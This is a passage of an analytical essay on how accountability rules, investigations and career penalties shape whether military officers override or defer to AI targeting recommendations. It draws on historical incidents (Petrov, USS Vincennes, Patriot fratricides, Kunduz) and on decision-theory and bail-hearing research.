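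Suppose the system warns that children are in a building, and the officer attacks anyway and kills them. An investigator could use the warning to argue that she should have checked further, chosen another weapon or suspended the attack. The protocol also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a school is being used militarily to presume that it is not, and a credible warning is a reason for doubt. This is an inference from the treaty, since no court appears to have ruled on an officer who ignored an AI's warning. She might still have a defence if the system had raised 20 false alarms that day.

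The legal position is very different if the system recommends a strike and the commander declines. As Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) emphasise in *Programmed to Obey*, the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never obliges anyone to carry them out. They recall George Orwell's account of an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but chose not to.

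Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than soldiers do. They still object to using such weapons without human control, because nobody could then spare a lawful target at the last moment. They accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh this objection. Their point about permission also implies that a recommendation to strike, even from a machine that applied the law of war perfectly, would show only that the officer was allowed to strike.

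Shany and Shereshevsky object less to decision-support systems, because a user who feels pressure to defer can still formally refuse. But they assume that a user defers because she believes the system is more accurate. An officer who defers because she fears punishment may believe it is less accurate. She keeps the formal choice they want to protect, yet she approves a strike she would otherwise have refused.

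The law of war treats the four possible combinations as follows:

| | Officer strikes | Officer holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends a strike | The recommendation helps her defence, but she must still have taken feasible precautions | No breach, even if the target escapes and kills soldiers |
| System warns against a strike | The warning strengthens the case against her if civilians die | No breach, even if the warning was false |

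When a commander is defending people, failing to act can be a breach. Article 58 of the protocol requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as it can. If a commander ignored a reliable warning of incoming missiles and left a town's residents in the open, her side could be in breach.

For an officer who considers only her own liability, these rules push the threshold for overriding the system to one extreme or the other. If the system recommends a strike, the law of war does not penalize her for wrongly refusing, so any doubt makes refusal safer. If the system warns against a strike, she faces no penalty for wrongly holding fire, so attacking is as safe for her only if she is certain the warning is false.

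An officer who thought a recommended strike was 70 per cent likely to be a mistake would therefore refuse it if the law of war were her only concern. But her armed force can order her to attack a lawful target, and punish her if she disobeys.

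## How armed forces could punish an override, and what they have done so far

If a commander ordered his staff to follow a targeting system unless they could show it was wrong, some overrides would become disobedience, which is a crime under American military law. No armed force is publicly known to have issued such an order. Even without one, an officer whose override ends badly could face a criminal court, an investigation or a promotion board, and each requires a different degree of fault. The American system is the easiest to examine because the United States has published several of its investigations in detail.

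### War crimes and failures of supervision

War crimes prosecutors must normally prove intent or knowledge. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, consider an operator who strikes civilians because software has misidentified them as fighters. He meant to hit that target but believed it was lawful, so a court would have to ask whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake of fact. An officer who attacks despite a warning of civilians, honestly believing the warning to be false, could offer a similar defence, though the record of the warning would make her belief harder to credit.

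A court can also convict a commander for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. American courts have been reluctant to do so. After soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, their company commander was acquitted because prosecutors had to show that he actually knew about the killings, as the US Navy lawyer Jessica Pyle (2019) explains in *The Culture of Command*.

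Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to make sure a system was properly tested, monitor it, and question its recommendations. That would raise the penalty for wrongly deferring. Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think that commanders of AI-enabled autonomous systems could never meet the "should have known" standard. They would instead ask whether the commander acted reasonably, given training on when the system may be used. If an approved weapon caused a foreseeable violation, the officials who approved it would be liable. An officer who used a system as she was trained to would then have a strong defence, and the penalty for wrongly deferring would fall. Both are proposals for changing the law.

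### Court-martial for negligence

In a court-martial, the armed forces' own criminal court, the charge most likely to fit a careless override is dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must show that the officer had a duty, that she knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that she failed to perform it, either wilfully or through negligence (a lack of reasonable care). The duty can come from a regulation, an order, a unit's written procedures or the customs of the service. Australia has a similar offence, negligent performance of duty.

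Suppose a unit's procedures require officers to check every target against the system and record a reason for any disagreement. An officer who overrides the system without recording a reason has neglected that duty, even if most of her colleagues would have made the same decision about the target. This charge would be much easier to prove than one based on her judgment about the target, because the court would not have to decide whether that judgment was reasonable.

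If someone dies, prosecutors can also consider negligent homicide, which requires only simple negligence in American military law, though civilian courts generally require more. Pyle quotes a military appeals court that justified the stricter rule in 1979 by pointing to how often service members handle weapons, explosives and aircraft.

An officer who holds fire could in theory face a charge of misbehaviour before the enemy, which covers anyone who wilfully fails to do their utmost to engage enemy forces when duty requires it. The charge would probably not fit an officer who held fire because she sincerely believed the target was a civilian.

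Prosecutors have had little success with commanders who made mistakes. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain was asleep, and the officer in charge of the bridge misidentified the other ship and, against Navy procedures, did not call him. The Navy removed the captain from command and charged him with dereliction, partly for failing to provide "adequate oversight" of the watch, but later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance. Pyle points out that "adequate" is ambiguous without a written standard, and that the Navy has often relied on the collision itself as proof. A charge that an officer gave inadequate weight to an AI's warning would have the same weakness.

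Pyle opens her paper with an imagined trial, set in 2026, of a captain whose autonomous system misidentified a ship and caused a fatal collision. She argues that captains should answer for such a machine as they do for a junior officer, since a program is more predictable than a person. Navy regulations call a captain's responsibility "absolute". This tradition counts against the reversal, because an officer who trusts a machine that turns out to be wrong still faces a heavy penalty. Pyle allows that a commander might bear less responsibility if a superior insisted on using the machine against the commander's advice.

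### Investigations and careers

An officer who makes a serious mistake is more likely to face an administrative investigation than a trial. In the US Army, a senior commander appoints an officer under Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 to establish what happened. The investigating officer's findings need only the greater weight of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely than not to be true, whereas a court-martial must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator who thought it 60 per cent likely that an officer had carelessly ignored a warning could make that finding against her, but a court-martial that was equally unsure would have to acquit her.

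She might also have fewer chances to defend herself. The form in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) lists the rights of a respondent (someone a formal board names as a subject of its inquiry), which include having a lawyer, seeing the evidence and questioning witnesses. In that investigation, which concerned an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, General John Campbell told the investigating officer to proceed without a respondent, so those rights did not apply. Campbell also approved only some of the general findings and rejected the rest as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike.

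After an investigation, a superior can reprimand an officer, order retraining or relieve her of command. The Navy can relieve a captain for "loss of confidence", which does not require proof that she broke a rule. After the Fitzgerald collision, it also relieved commanders at three higher levels. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* acknowledges that a reprimand can limit an officer's advancement. Her service can also later deny her promotion or discharge her.

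A promotion board can add to the penalty without reopening the original incident. It chooses among many candidates for a limited number of places, and it does not have to tell an officer why it passed her over. If two majors are otherwise equal and one has an investigation on file, the board can choose the other. An officer who followed a bad recommendation could lose a promotion in the same way. Promotion boards therefore make overriding riskier for a career than deferring only if investigators criticise overrides more often or more severely than they criticise deferrals.

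### Why lawsuits would add little pressure

Doctors worry about lawsuits, but almost nobody can sue an American officer over a decision in combat. A 1988 law generally makes the government the defendant when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, and the government has kept its immunity against claims that arise from combat in wartime. The Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. If the officer at 02:47 were American, neither a family she bombed nor soldiers wounded by a man she let escape could expect to win damages from her.

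After an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of the passengers tested the combat exception by suing the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992.

A patient's lawyer can make a hospital hand over the record of an override, but the family of someone killed in an air strike usually has to rely on the armed force to investigate itself. Officers would therefore face pressure mainly from internal investigations and the risk of damage to their careers. Civilian jurors' tendency to judge doctors more harshly for overriding AI would matter only if officers judged one another the same way.

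### Who could punish each kind of mistake

The system can advise striking or holding fire, and the officer can follow the advice or override it. Each combination can lead to a different kind of harm.

| System's advice | Officer's decision | Harm if the decision is wrong | Who could punish her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Follows it and strikes | Civilians or friendly troops die | Her superiors, for failing to verify the target; a court-martial, for dereliction or negligent homicide |
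| Strike | Overrides it and holds fire | The target escapes and may kill people later | Her superiors, through relief or a poor performance report; a court-martial, if she disobeyed an order or neglected a duty to defend others |
| Hold fire | Follows it and holds fire | An enemy escapes or attacks | Her superiors, though the advice helps her defence; a court-martial, on the same grounds as when she overrides advice to strike |
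| Hold fire | Overrides it and strikes | Civilians or friendly troops die after a warning | Her superiors or a court-martial, with the warning as evidence; a war-crimes court, if she knew the victims were civilians |

For most recommended strikes, an officer has more to fear from these bodies if she wrongly follows the advice than if she wrongly refuses it, because the harm from a refusal is harder to prove. Accountability would therefore encourage her to hold fire when in doubt.

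An officer has more reason to fear punishment for refusing a recommendation when a mistaken refusal would quickly kill people on her own side. If an air-defence system recommends firing at an approaching missile, the officer holds fire, and the missile kills soldiers, investigators can establish her mistake within hours. A commander who refuses a recommended strike against fighters attacking one of her patrols is in a similar position. In these situations, fear of punishment could push an officer to attack against her own judgment.

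### How logs make overrides visible

None of these bodies can punish an override that nobody knows about. An officer who rejects a colleague's spoken suggestion may leave no record of it, but software can store the recommendation, the data on the screen and her response, timed to the second.

An override is easier to see in a log than a deferral, because a deferral looks the same as agreement unless the officer writes down her doubts. An investigator who reads the log after a bad strike will see that she approved the recommendation but may never learn that she thought it was probably wrong.

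This can change an officer's incentives even if the punishments stay the same. Suppose the penalty is 4 units for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong deferral. Without a log, investigators discover only a quarter of wrong overrides, but they discover every wrong deferral because the deaths are conspicuous. The expected penalties are then 1 unit for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong deferral. An officer who considers only her own expected penalty overrides whenever she thinks the chance that the machine is wrong is above one in three. If a log reveals every override, the expected penalty for a wrong one rises to 4, and she overrides only when she thinks that chance is above two in three.

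In *Military AI*, Probasco, a former naval officer, and Jang, a philosopher, extend the idea of recording overrides (Probasco and Jang, 2025). They imagine a drone flying over a massacre like the one at My Lai, where the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed several times to protect villagers from other American soldiers. The drone identifies the people below as civilians and sends the troops a message to stop. In one version, it also records the local commander's decision to disregard this information and reports it to a higher headquarters.

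Probasco and Jang distinguish between AI as a tool, a coach and an enforcer. A tool performs a narrow task, whereas a coach can recommend which goals to put first, such as protecting civilians over destroying the enemy. An enforcer leaves people no real freedom to refuse, as a drone would if it threatened to shoot them. They still count the reporting drone as a coach, but say its reports leave the commander less freedom, just as a player has less freedom when her coach can remove her from the team.

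In the My Lai example, the commander is plainly in the wrong, and a report might stop the killing. But the same equipment could also report a commander who refused to attack. It could alert headquarters before anyone knew whether she was right, and a superior could call to demand an explanation while she was still deciding. She might then give way even though no harm had occurred and no one had formally punished her.

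Probasco and Jang do not recommend giving AI this role. In their view, military units have been losing independence since navies installed radios on warships. They also suggest that senior leaders in Russia and China might use such systems to avoid relying on junior officers whose training or judgment they distrust.

### Petrov and the missing log entries, 1983

There are few public cases in which armed forces had to judge someone who had acted against a machine. The best known is Stanislav Petrov's. On 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles,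 he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

No official investigation is public, so the account of what followed depends heavily on Petrov's later interviews. He said his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log during the alarm. He explained that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. In his view, the army could not reward him without embarrassing the people responsible for the system.

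If Petrov's account is accurate, an army with a stake in a machine's reputation used a paperwork offence to punish him for correctly overriding the machine. A rule that requires officers to record their reasons for every override could let an army do the same. Because Petrov was right, his case cannot show how an army treats someone whose override causes harm.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner on radar, and the recorded data show that the airliner climbed steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

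The crew of the USS Vincennes came to believe that Iran Air Flight 655 was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a single military identification signal, which may have come from an aircraft still on the ground. Later, a sailor who monitored air traffic reported that the plane was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than a minute to make his final decision. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard the plane.

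Investigators could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes. The Navy flew the tapes to a laboratory in Virginia, where analysts reconstructed every button press by the console operators. The tapes contradicted the testimony so sharply that the lead investigator sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The two experts suggested that the sailor who reported the descent was already convinced he was watching an attack, and that under stress his mind had rejected the data that did not fit.

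The tapes also contradicted the first official account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the plane was diving outside its normal corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The published report discloses only one sanction. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter because he did not consider the adviser culpable. He added that such letters are supposed to be private and not affect a career, and that so much publicity had made this impossible. The secretary of defense ordered Crist to withdraw the letter. In 1990 Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, for his service as captain.

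Crowe accepted that the Aegis data were accurate and that the crew had made mistakes, but refused to treat the mistakes as proof of fault. He argued that a captain in combat has to rely on his team and cannot check every report himself. He also thought the false report of a descent was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings.

This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people who contradict an accurate machine will be punished severely, although nobody on the Vincennes knowingly rejected the machine's advice. Aegis displayed measurements but could not identify the type of aircraft, and the large screens Captain Rogers watched did not show altitude. If a system had displayed "probable airliner" and Rogers had fired anyway, Crowe would have had much more trouble defending him.

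### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Investigators examined two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which crews accepted a machine's mistake. Both involved Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software classifies approaching objects. On 23 March, it classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot missile shot the jet down, killing the pilot.

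The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and had followed the rules on self-defence. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for anti-radar missiles were too broad, and the battery lacked communications that might have given it a fuller picture of nearby aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

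Neither crew is publicly known to have been court-martialed, though reprimands could have remained private. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had operated too automatically and recommended giving operators more control.

These outcomes fit the prediction that an officer who follows the machine will have a good defence. But the crew in the Tornado case also believed a missile was coming towards them, and soldiers who reasonably think they are defending themselves have a strong defence whether or not a computer advised them. Nothing suggests the crew privately doubted the classification, so the case is evidence of how investigators treat trust in a machine, not of people deferring out of fear.

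### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that insurgents controlled. The crew fired for roughly half an hour. MSF eventually counted 42 deaths.

Campbell described the targeting errors at a press briefing that November. The gunship had left its usual flight path because the crew thought someone had fired a missile at it. When they entered the coordinates of the intended building, the targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a description from the ground force and settled on the hospital. Later, from a closer position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list,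 but the crew did not have ready access to it during the attack.

Of the four cases, Kunduz comes closest to an attacker wrongly overriding a system. The crew trusted the description over a system that was by then correct. Their choice is easier to understand because the same system had just pointed them to an empty field. Connecticut Public's *Attack On MSF Hospital A 'Tragic But Avoidable Accident,' Pentagon Finds* (2015) reports that investigators blamed human error compounded by malfunctioning computers and communication failures.

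The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant punishment, but nobody faced a court-martial. According to CENTCOM (2016), commanders removed or suspended people from command, issued reprimands and ordered counselling and retraining. Boards also reviewed whether three members of the aircrew should keep their flight certification.

Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that this view conflicts with some interpretations of international law. When the commanders chose administrative measures, they also treated the equipment failures as a mitigating factor. An officer who overrode a system that had worked perfectly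 could not make that argument. As machines become more reliable, officers may lose one of the usual reasons for leniency, even if the rules do not become harsher.

The published accounts do not show which mistake led to which punishment. Some of the 16 may have been reprimanded for communicating poorly or reacting slowly to MSF's calls for help, and not for relying on the description over the targeting system.

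### Whether the record fits the prediction

If armed forces punished wrong overrides more than wrong acceptances, the Vincennes and Kunduz crews should have fared worse than the Patriot crews. The people involved at Kunduz did, but the Vincennes crew did not. One Vincennes officer received a letter, which his superiors then withdrew, even though far more people had died than in either of the other cases.

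Time pressure and self-defence explain the differences at least as well. The Vincennes and Patriot crews thought they were under attack and had about a minute or less to decide. The gunship's crew fired at a building for half an hour, though nobody in it was attacking them. A board could have been hardest on those responsible at Kunduz even if it ignored what the machines had shown.

Another naval case suggests that armed forces may punish inaction severely when their own people die. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew knew the jet was approaching but failed to defend the ship. The Navy relieved and reprimanded the captain, and his career ended. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. The captain of the Vincennes, who kept his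 command after shooting down the airliner, was operating under those rules when he fired, 14 months after the attack on the Stark.

The treatment of the Stark's captain shows how the reversal could work in air defence, although he had not rejected an AI's advice. An officer who remembered the two captains would conclude that failing to fire at a real threat would endanger her career more than firing at a false one. If a system then recommended firing, she could fire against her own judgment and cite both the rules and the recommendation in her defence.

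None of these incidents involved a modern AI decision-support system or a commander who knowingly refused an explicit recommendation to strike and was proved wrong. No publicly known inquiry in 2025 or 2026 appears to have faulted an officer for following or rejecting AI output. But armed forces keep many investigations secret, and an inquiry could criticise an officer for failing to verify a target without disclosing that software had proposed it.

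## How officers would respond, and what is lost when they stop overriding

Officers would have to guess how an inquiry would treat an override, because there is no public precedent. Even a severe penalty would change few decisions if officers were nearly always sure whether they or the AI was right, or if they cared far more about preventing harm than about their careers. It would change many more if they were often unsure.

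### The point at which an officer overrides

The earlier calculation for the officer at 02:47 left out her concern for the people who might die. To include it, let *q* be her estimate of the probability that the machine is wrong, and let *L* be the weight she gives to the harm itself, which for simplicity is the same for both kinds of mistake. Let *D* be the penalty for a wrong override and *F* the penalty for a wrong deferral, both in the same units as *L*.

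If she overrides, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected cost is (1 − *q*)(*L* + *D*). If she defers, her expected cost is *q*(*L* + *F*). Overriding costs her less when

*q* > (*L* + *D*) / (2*L* + *D* + *F*)

| Weight on the harm (*L*) | Wrong-override penalty (*D*) | Wrong-deferral penalty (*F*) | She overrides if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 20% |
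| 1 | 3 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 57% |

The usual view of accountability assumes that *F* is larger than *D*, while the reversal assumes that *D* is larger. With the numbers in the table, moving from the first assumption to the second raises her threshold from 20 to 80 per cent.

Suppose an officer faces 100 decisions, and in each she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the machine is wrong. If she overrides every time, she can expect 30 mistakes. If she defers every time, she can expect 70. If fear of blame makes her override only when she is at least 80 per cent sure the machine is wrong, she will defer in all 100 cases and can expect 40 more mistakes than if she had overridden. These figures are illustrative. They assume that the machine is wrong about as often as she thinks, that wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring do equal harm, and that she can only follow the advice or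 reject it.

A heavy penalty for wrong deferral can do just as much damage as one for wrong overrides. An officer facing it might override whenever she thinks the chance that the machine is wrong is above 20 per cent. If she correctly puts that chance at 30 per cent in each of 100 cases, she overrides every time and makes about 70 mistakes, where deferring would have led to about 30.

The last row of the table shows that concern about the harm pulls the threshold back towards one half. With no penalty for wrong deferral, an officer who is 70 per cent sure that the machine is wrong still overrides it if she gives the harm more than three-quarters of the weight she gives the penalty for a wrong override. To approve the strike at 02:47 out of fear, she would have to care more about a reprimand than about a dead family. Some people might, but most officers probably would not. Officers are more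 likely to put the penalty first when the harm is small, such as a wasted patrol or a convoy sent by the slower road. Fear of blame may therefore distort routine decisions more than strikes, although routine decisions also lead to fewer inquiries.

### A model of people who fear contradicting advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) works out the consequences of this pressure mathematically. In the paper's model, a designer chooses when an algorithm recommends a safe or a risky action, and a decision-maker sees the recommendation and also has evidence of her own. The main example is a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, which is the safe action, or release him, which is the risky one. The algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants, while the judge hears this defendant answer questions in court.

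The judge can err by jailing someone who would have behaved, or by releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to return. She and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is, but she suffers an extra personal loss (*D* in the formula above) if her mistake went against the recommendation. The model has no counterpart to *F*.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why the extra cost might exist. One is institutional, such as an audit or a malpractice suit. The other is psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure losses. If a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain, the extra cost would equal the harm itself and the override threshold would be 67 per cent. An officer might then defer too often even in a force that never punished an override.

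In this model, a recommendation improves the judge's decisions by giving her information, but makes them worse by changing how much risk she will accept. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad. Without the extra penalty, she releases a defendant if she puts the chance of misconduct at 50 per cent or less. If the algorithm recommends jail and the extra penalty is three times the harm of the mistake itself, she releases him only if the chance is 20 per cent or less.

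One of their examples is simple enough to calculate. The judge's evidence and the algorithm's evidence are each a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail if its own number is above one half. McLaughlin and Spiess leave the costs as symbols. If each mistake costs 1 unit, the error rates are:

| How the judge decides | Share of decisions that are wrong |
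|---|---|
| Alone, without the algorithm | 25% |
| By copying the algorithm every time | 25% |
| With the algorithm's advice and no extra cost | 12.5% |
| With the advice and an extra cost of 3 for errors against it | 17% |

The advice halves the judge's errors because she and the algorithm have different information. The extra penalty removes more than a third of that improvement. As the penalty grows, she ignores more of her own evidence, and her error rate rises back towards 25 per cent.

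McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty for wrongly overriding advice never makes people follow it less and never improves their decisions from the designer's point of view. The penalty can even make having a recommendation worse than having none. Suppose a judge working alone is right 80 per cent of the time and a new algorithm is right 60 per cent of the time. If she is too frightened to contradict it, her error rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. The effect is weakest when she is certain of the answer, because she has no mistake to fear, and strongest in hard cases.

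They also consider a penalty for every override, whether or not it turns out to be wrong. In an armed force, this might be a form to fill in or an awkward call from headquarters. Someone who faces such a penalty may follow advice she knows is wrong, which never happens if she is penalised only for errors. If *L* is 1 and there are no other penalties, a penalty of 0.4 for each override raises the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent, and a penalty of 1 stops her overriding altogether.

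They show that the best recommendation generally differs from the decision the algorithm would make if it were in charge, because the person will combine the advice with her own evidence. They also show that, under some technical assumptions and while the extra cost is small, the designer should give a recommendation less often if people are afraid to contradict it. If officers did not dare to strike after a warning of civilians, a designer who followed this result would make the system warn less readily. That conclusion depends on treating the officers' extra caution as a loss, and a force that wanted more caution would disagree.

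Giving the algorithm a third answer, "don't know", does more good. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm with this option can always be set up so that the person and the algorithm together do at least as well as either alone, provided that a mistake after "don't know" carries no extra penalty. Where an algorithm displays a probability instead of a recommendation, hiding the middling scores can help in a similar way, because although people lose some information, they are free to use their own. An armed force that hid a score of 0.55 from an officer would also have to hide it from investigators, or she could still be blamed for contradicting a number she never saw.

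### What judges and umpires did when the cost of a mistake changed

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides the best field evidence on how recommendations change incentives, using about 131,000 cases from bail hearings in Kentucky. Judges decided by telephone in a few minutes, after a court official described the defendant. The official could also mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which was based on a points score. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same.

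Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50 per cent compared with high-risk cases. Part of that rise might have occurred because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

If recommendations only passed on information, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it made a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge, who could point to the legislature's recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. In the terms used for officers, *F* had fallen. The effort of overriding can hardly explain the change, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

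Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected, so it is an inference that reduced liability explains their behaviour. Judges may instead have taken the law as a statement of what elected legislators wanted. Officers might similarly follow a system's recommendation because they take it as a sign of what their general wants. The recommendation was also far from binding in practice. Judges had been lenient in about a third of all cases before the law, so a 50 per cent increase suggests that they still rejected the advice in roughly half of the cases it covered.

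Elections provide a more direct test of whether people defer more when a mistake could hurt them more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct changed little, so the extra compliance seems to have achieved little. The pattern fits the idea that people defer more when they have more to lose, but judges who want votes may also become harsher for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

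Tennis umpires faced a different kind of pressure once a ball-tracking system called Hawk-Eye could overrule them in public. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares their mistakes before and after the change. Among balls landing within 100 millimetres of a line, umpires had wrongly called 11.6 per cent of serves and 15.6 per cent of other shots before Hawk-Eye. Afterwards they made fewer mistakes on the other shots, but their average on serves did not clearly change. They did improve on serves landing between 20 and 100 millimetres from the line, so they seem not to have improved on the closest ones. Those calls are difficult and must be made quickly, as serves averaged 150 kilometres an hour, against 83 for other shots.

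The umpires decided before seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so they had no advice to override. Their record still bears on the claim that accountability makes officers check more carefully. It suggests that scrutiny improves performance where more care can help, but perhaps not where people are already at the limit of what they can see, and an officer with ninety seconds may be near that limit.

People often override machines when doing so carries little personal risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's advice 70 per cent of the time and a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The laboratory participants may have kept their predictions partly because they had no career at stake.

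A small trial might also mislead an armed force about how its officers will behave later. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw an algorithm's risk scores only in even-numbered cases. They argue that a judge who sees the scores in half her cases may ignore them to keep her decisions consistent, and may rely on them far more once they appear in every case. They model this effect but have not observed it. If they are right, a force that tested a system on half its missions could underestimate how much officers would defer once it was in general use.

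### When deferral is the better choice

The calculation of 40 extra mistakes assumed that the officer's doubts were accurate. A person is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the officer is badly calibrated, and in each of 100 cases she says there is a 70 per cent chance that the machine is wrong, but it is wrong in only 30. Overriding it every time would lead to 70 mistakes and deferring would lead to 30, so a penalty that makes her defer prevents 40 mistakes.

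If an officer would otherwise override the AI whenever she thought it was probably wrong, a penalty for overriding changes only the decisions in which she puts the chance that it is wrong between 50 per cent and her new threshold for overriding. If wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring do equal harm, the penalty reduces total harm when the AI is right in more than half of those decisions.

A moderate penalty can pass this test when a heavy one fails. Suppose an officer disagrees with the machine 100 times. In 60 cases she is 70 per cent sure it is wrong, and it is wrong in 24 of them. In the other 40 she is 95 per cent sure, and it is wrong in 34.

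| Penalty for a wrong override | What she does | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overrides in all 100 cases | 42 |
| Moderate (threshold 80%) | Overrides only in the 40 cases where she is nearly certain | 30 |
| So heavy that she never overrides | Defers in all 100 cases | 58 |

An armed force would need figures like these to set the right penalty, and it could rarely get them. Whether a penalty deters an officer also depends on her confidence, which is a poor guide to her accuracy. One major might be 90 per cent sure whenever she disagrees with the machine but right only half the time, while another is 70 per cent sure and right 70 per cent of the time. A penalty that deters officers who are less than 80 per cent sure would stop the second major from overriding but not the first.

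*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded that, on most of the evidence then available, letting officials override an algorithm did not improve outcomes. Overrides also did harm in a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, described in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). Merchants there overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

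But those merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history to learn from. They lost money by overriding it on products in decline. Warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba also improved on an algorithm that chose box sizes, because it did not account for which items they could fold or squash.

Some professionals also seem to be better at overriding than others. *Man and machine* reports a study of 62 judges in which a subset made better decisions than the algorithm, possibly because they picked out the useful signals in the extra information they had. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff who screened calls to a child-welfare service changed their decisions after getting a risk-scoring tool, but did not always follow it. The scores were sometimes wrong, and the study concludes that people can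 help guard against harm from such errors.

For the officer at 02:47, the source of her doubt matters more than its strength. If her doubt comes from footage the system has also analysed, she is only reinterpreting the same evidence, but a patrol's report may give her information the system does not have. A penalty that treated both overrides alike would discourage the valuable one as well as the doubtful one.

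Commanders have a further reason to defer when a plan has several steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if designers assume people will always comply with an algorithm, even rare departures from it can produce worse results than either the algorithm or the person alone. Suppose a system sends the bridging equipment north on Monday and the infantry north on Tuesday. A commander who accepts Monday's advice and rejects Tuesday's has infantry at the southern crossing without a bridge. He would have done better to plan the whole operation himself. The same mathematics also allows a mix of human and algorithmic decisions to outperform both, so the result supports designing systems that expect overrides at least as much as it supports forbidding them.

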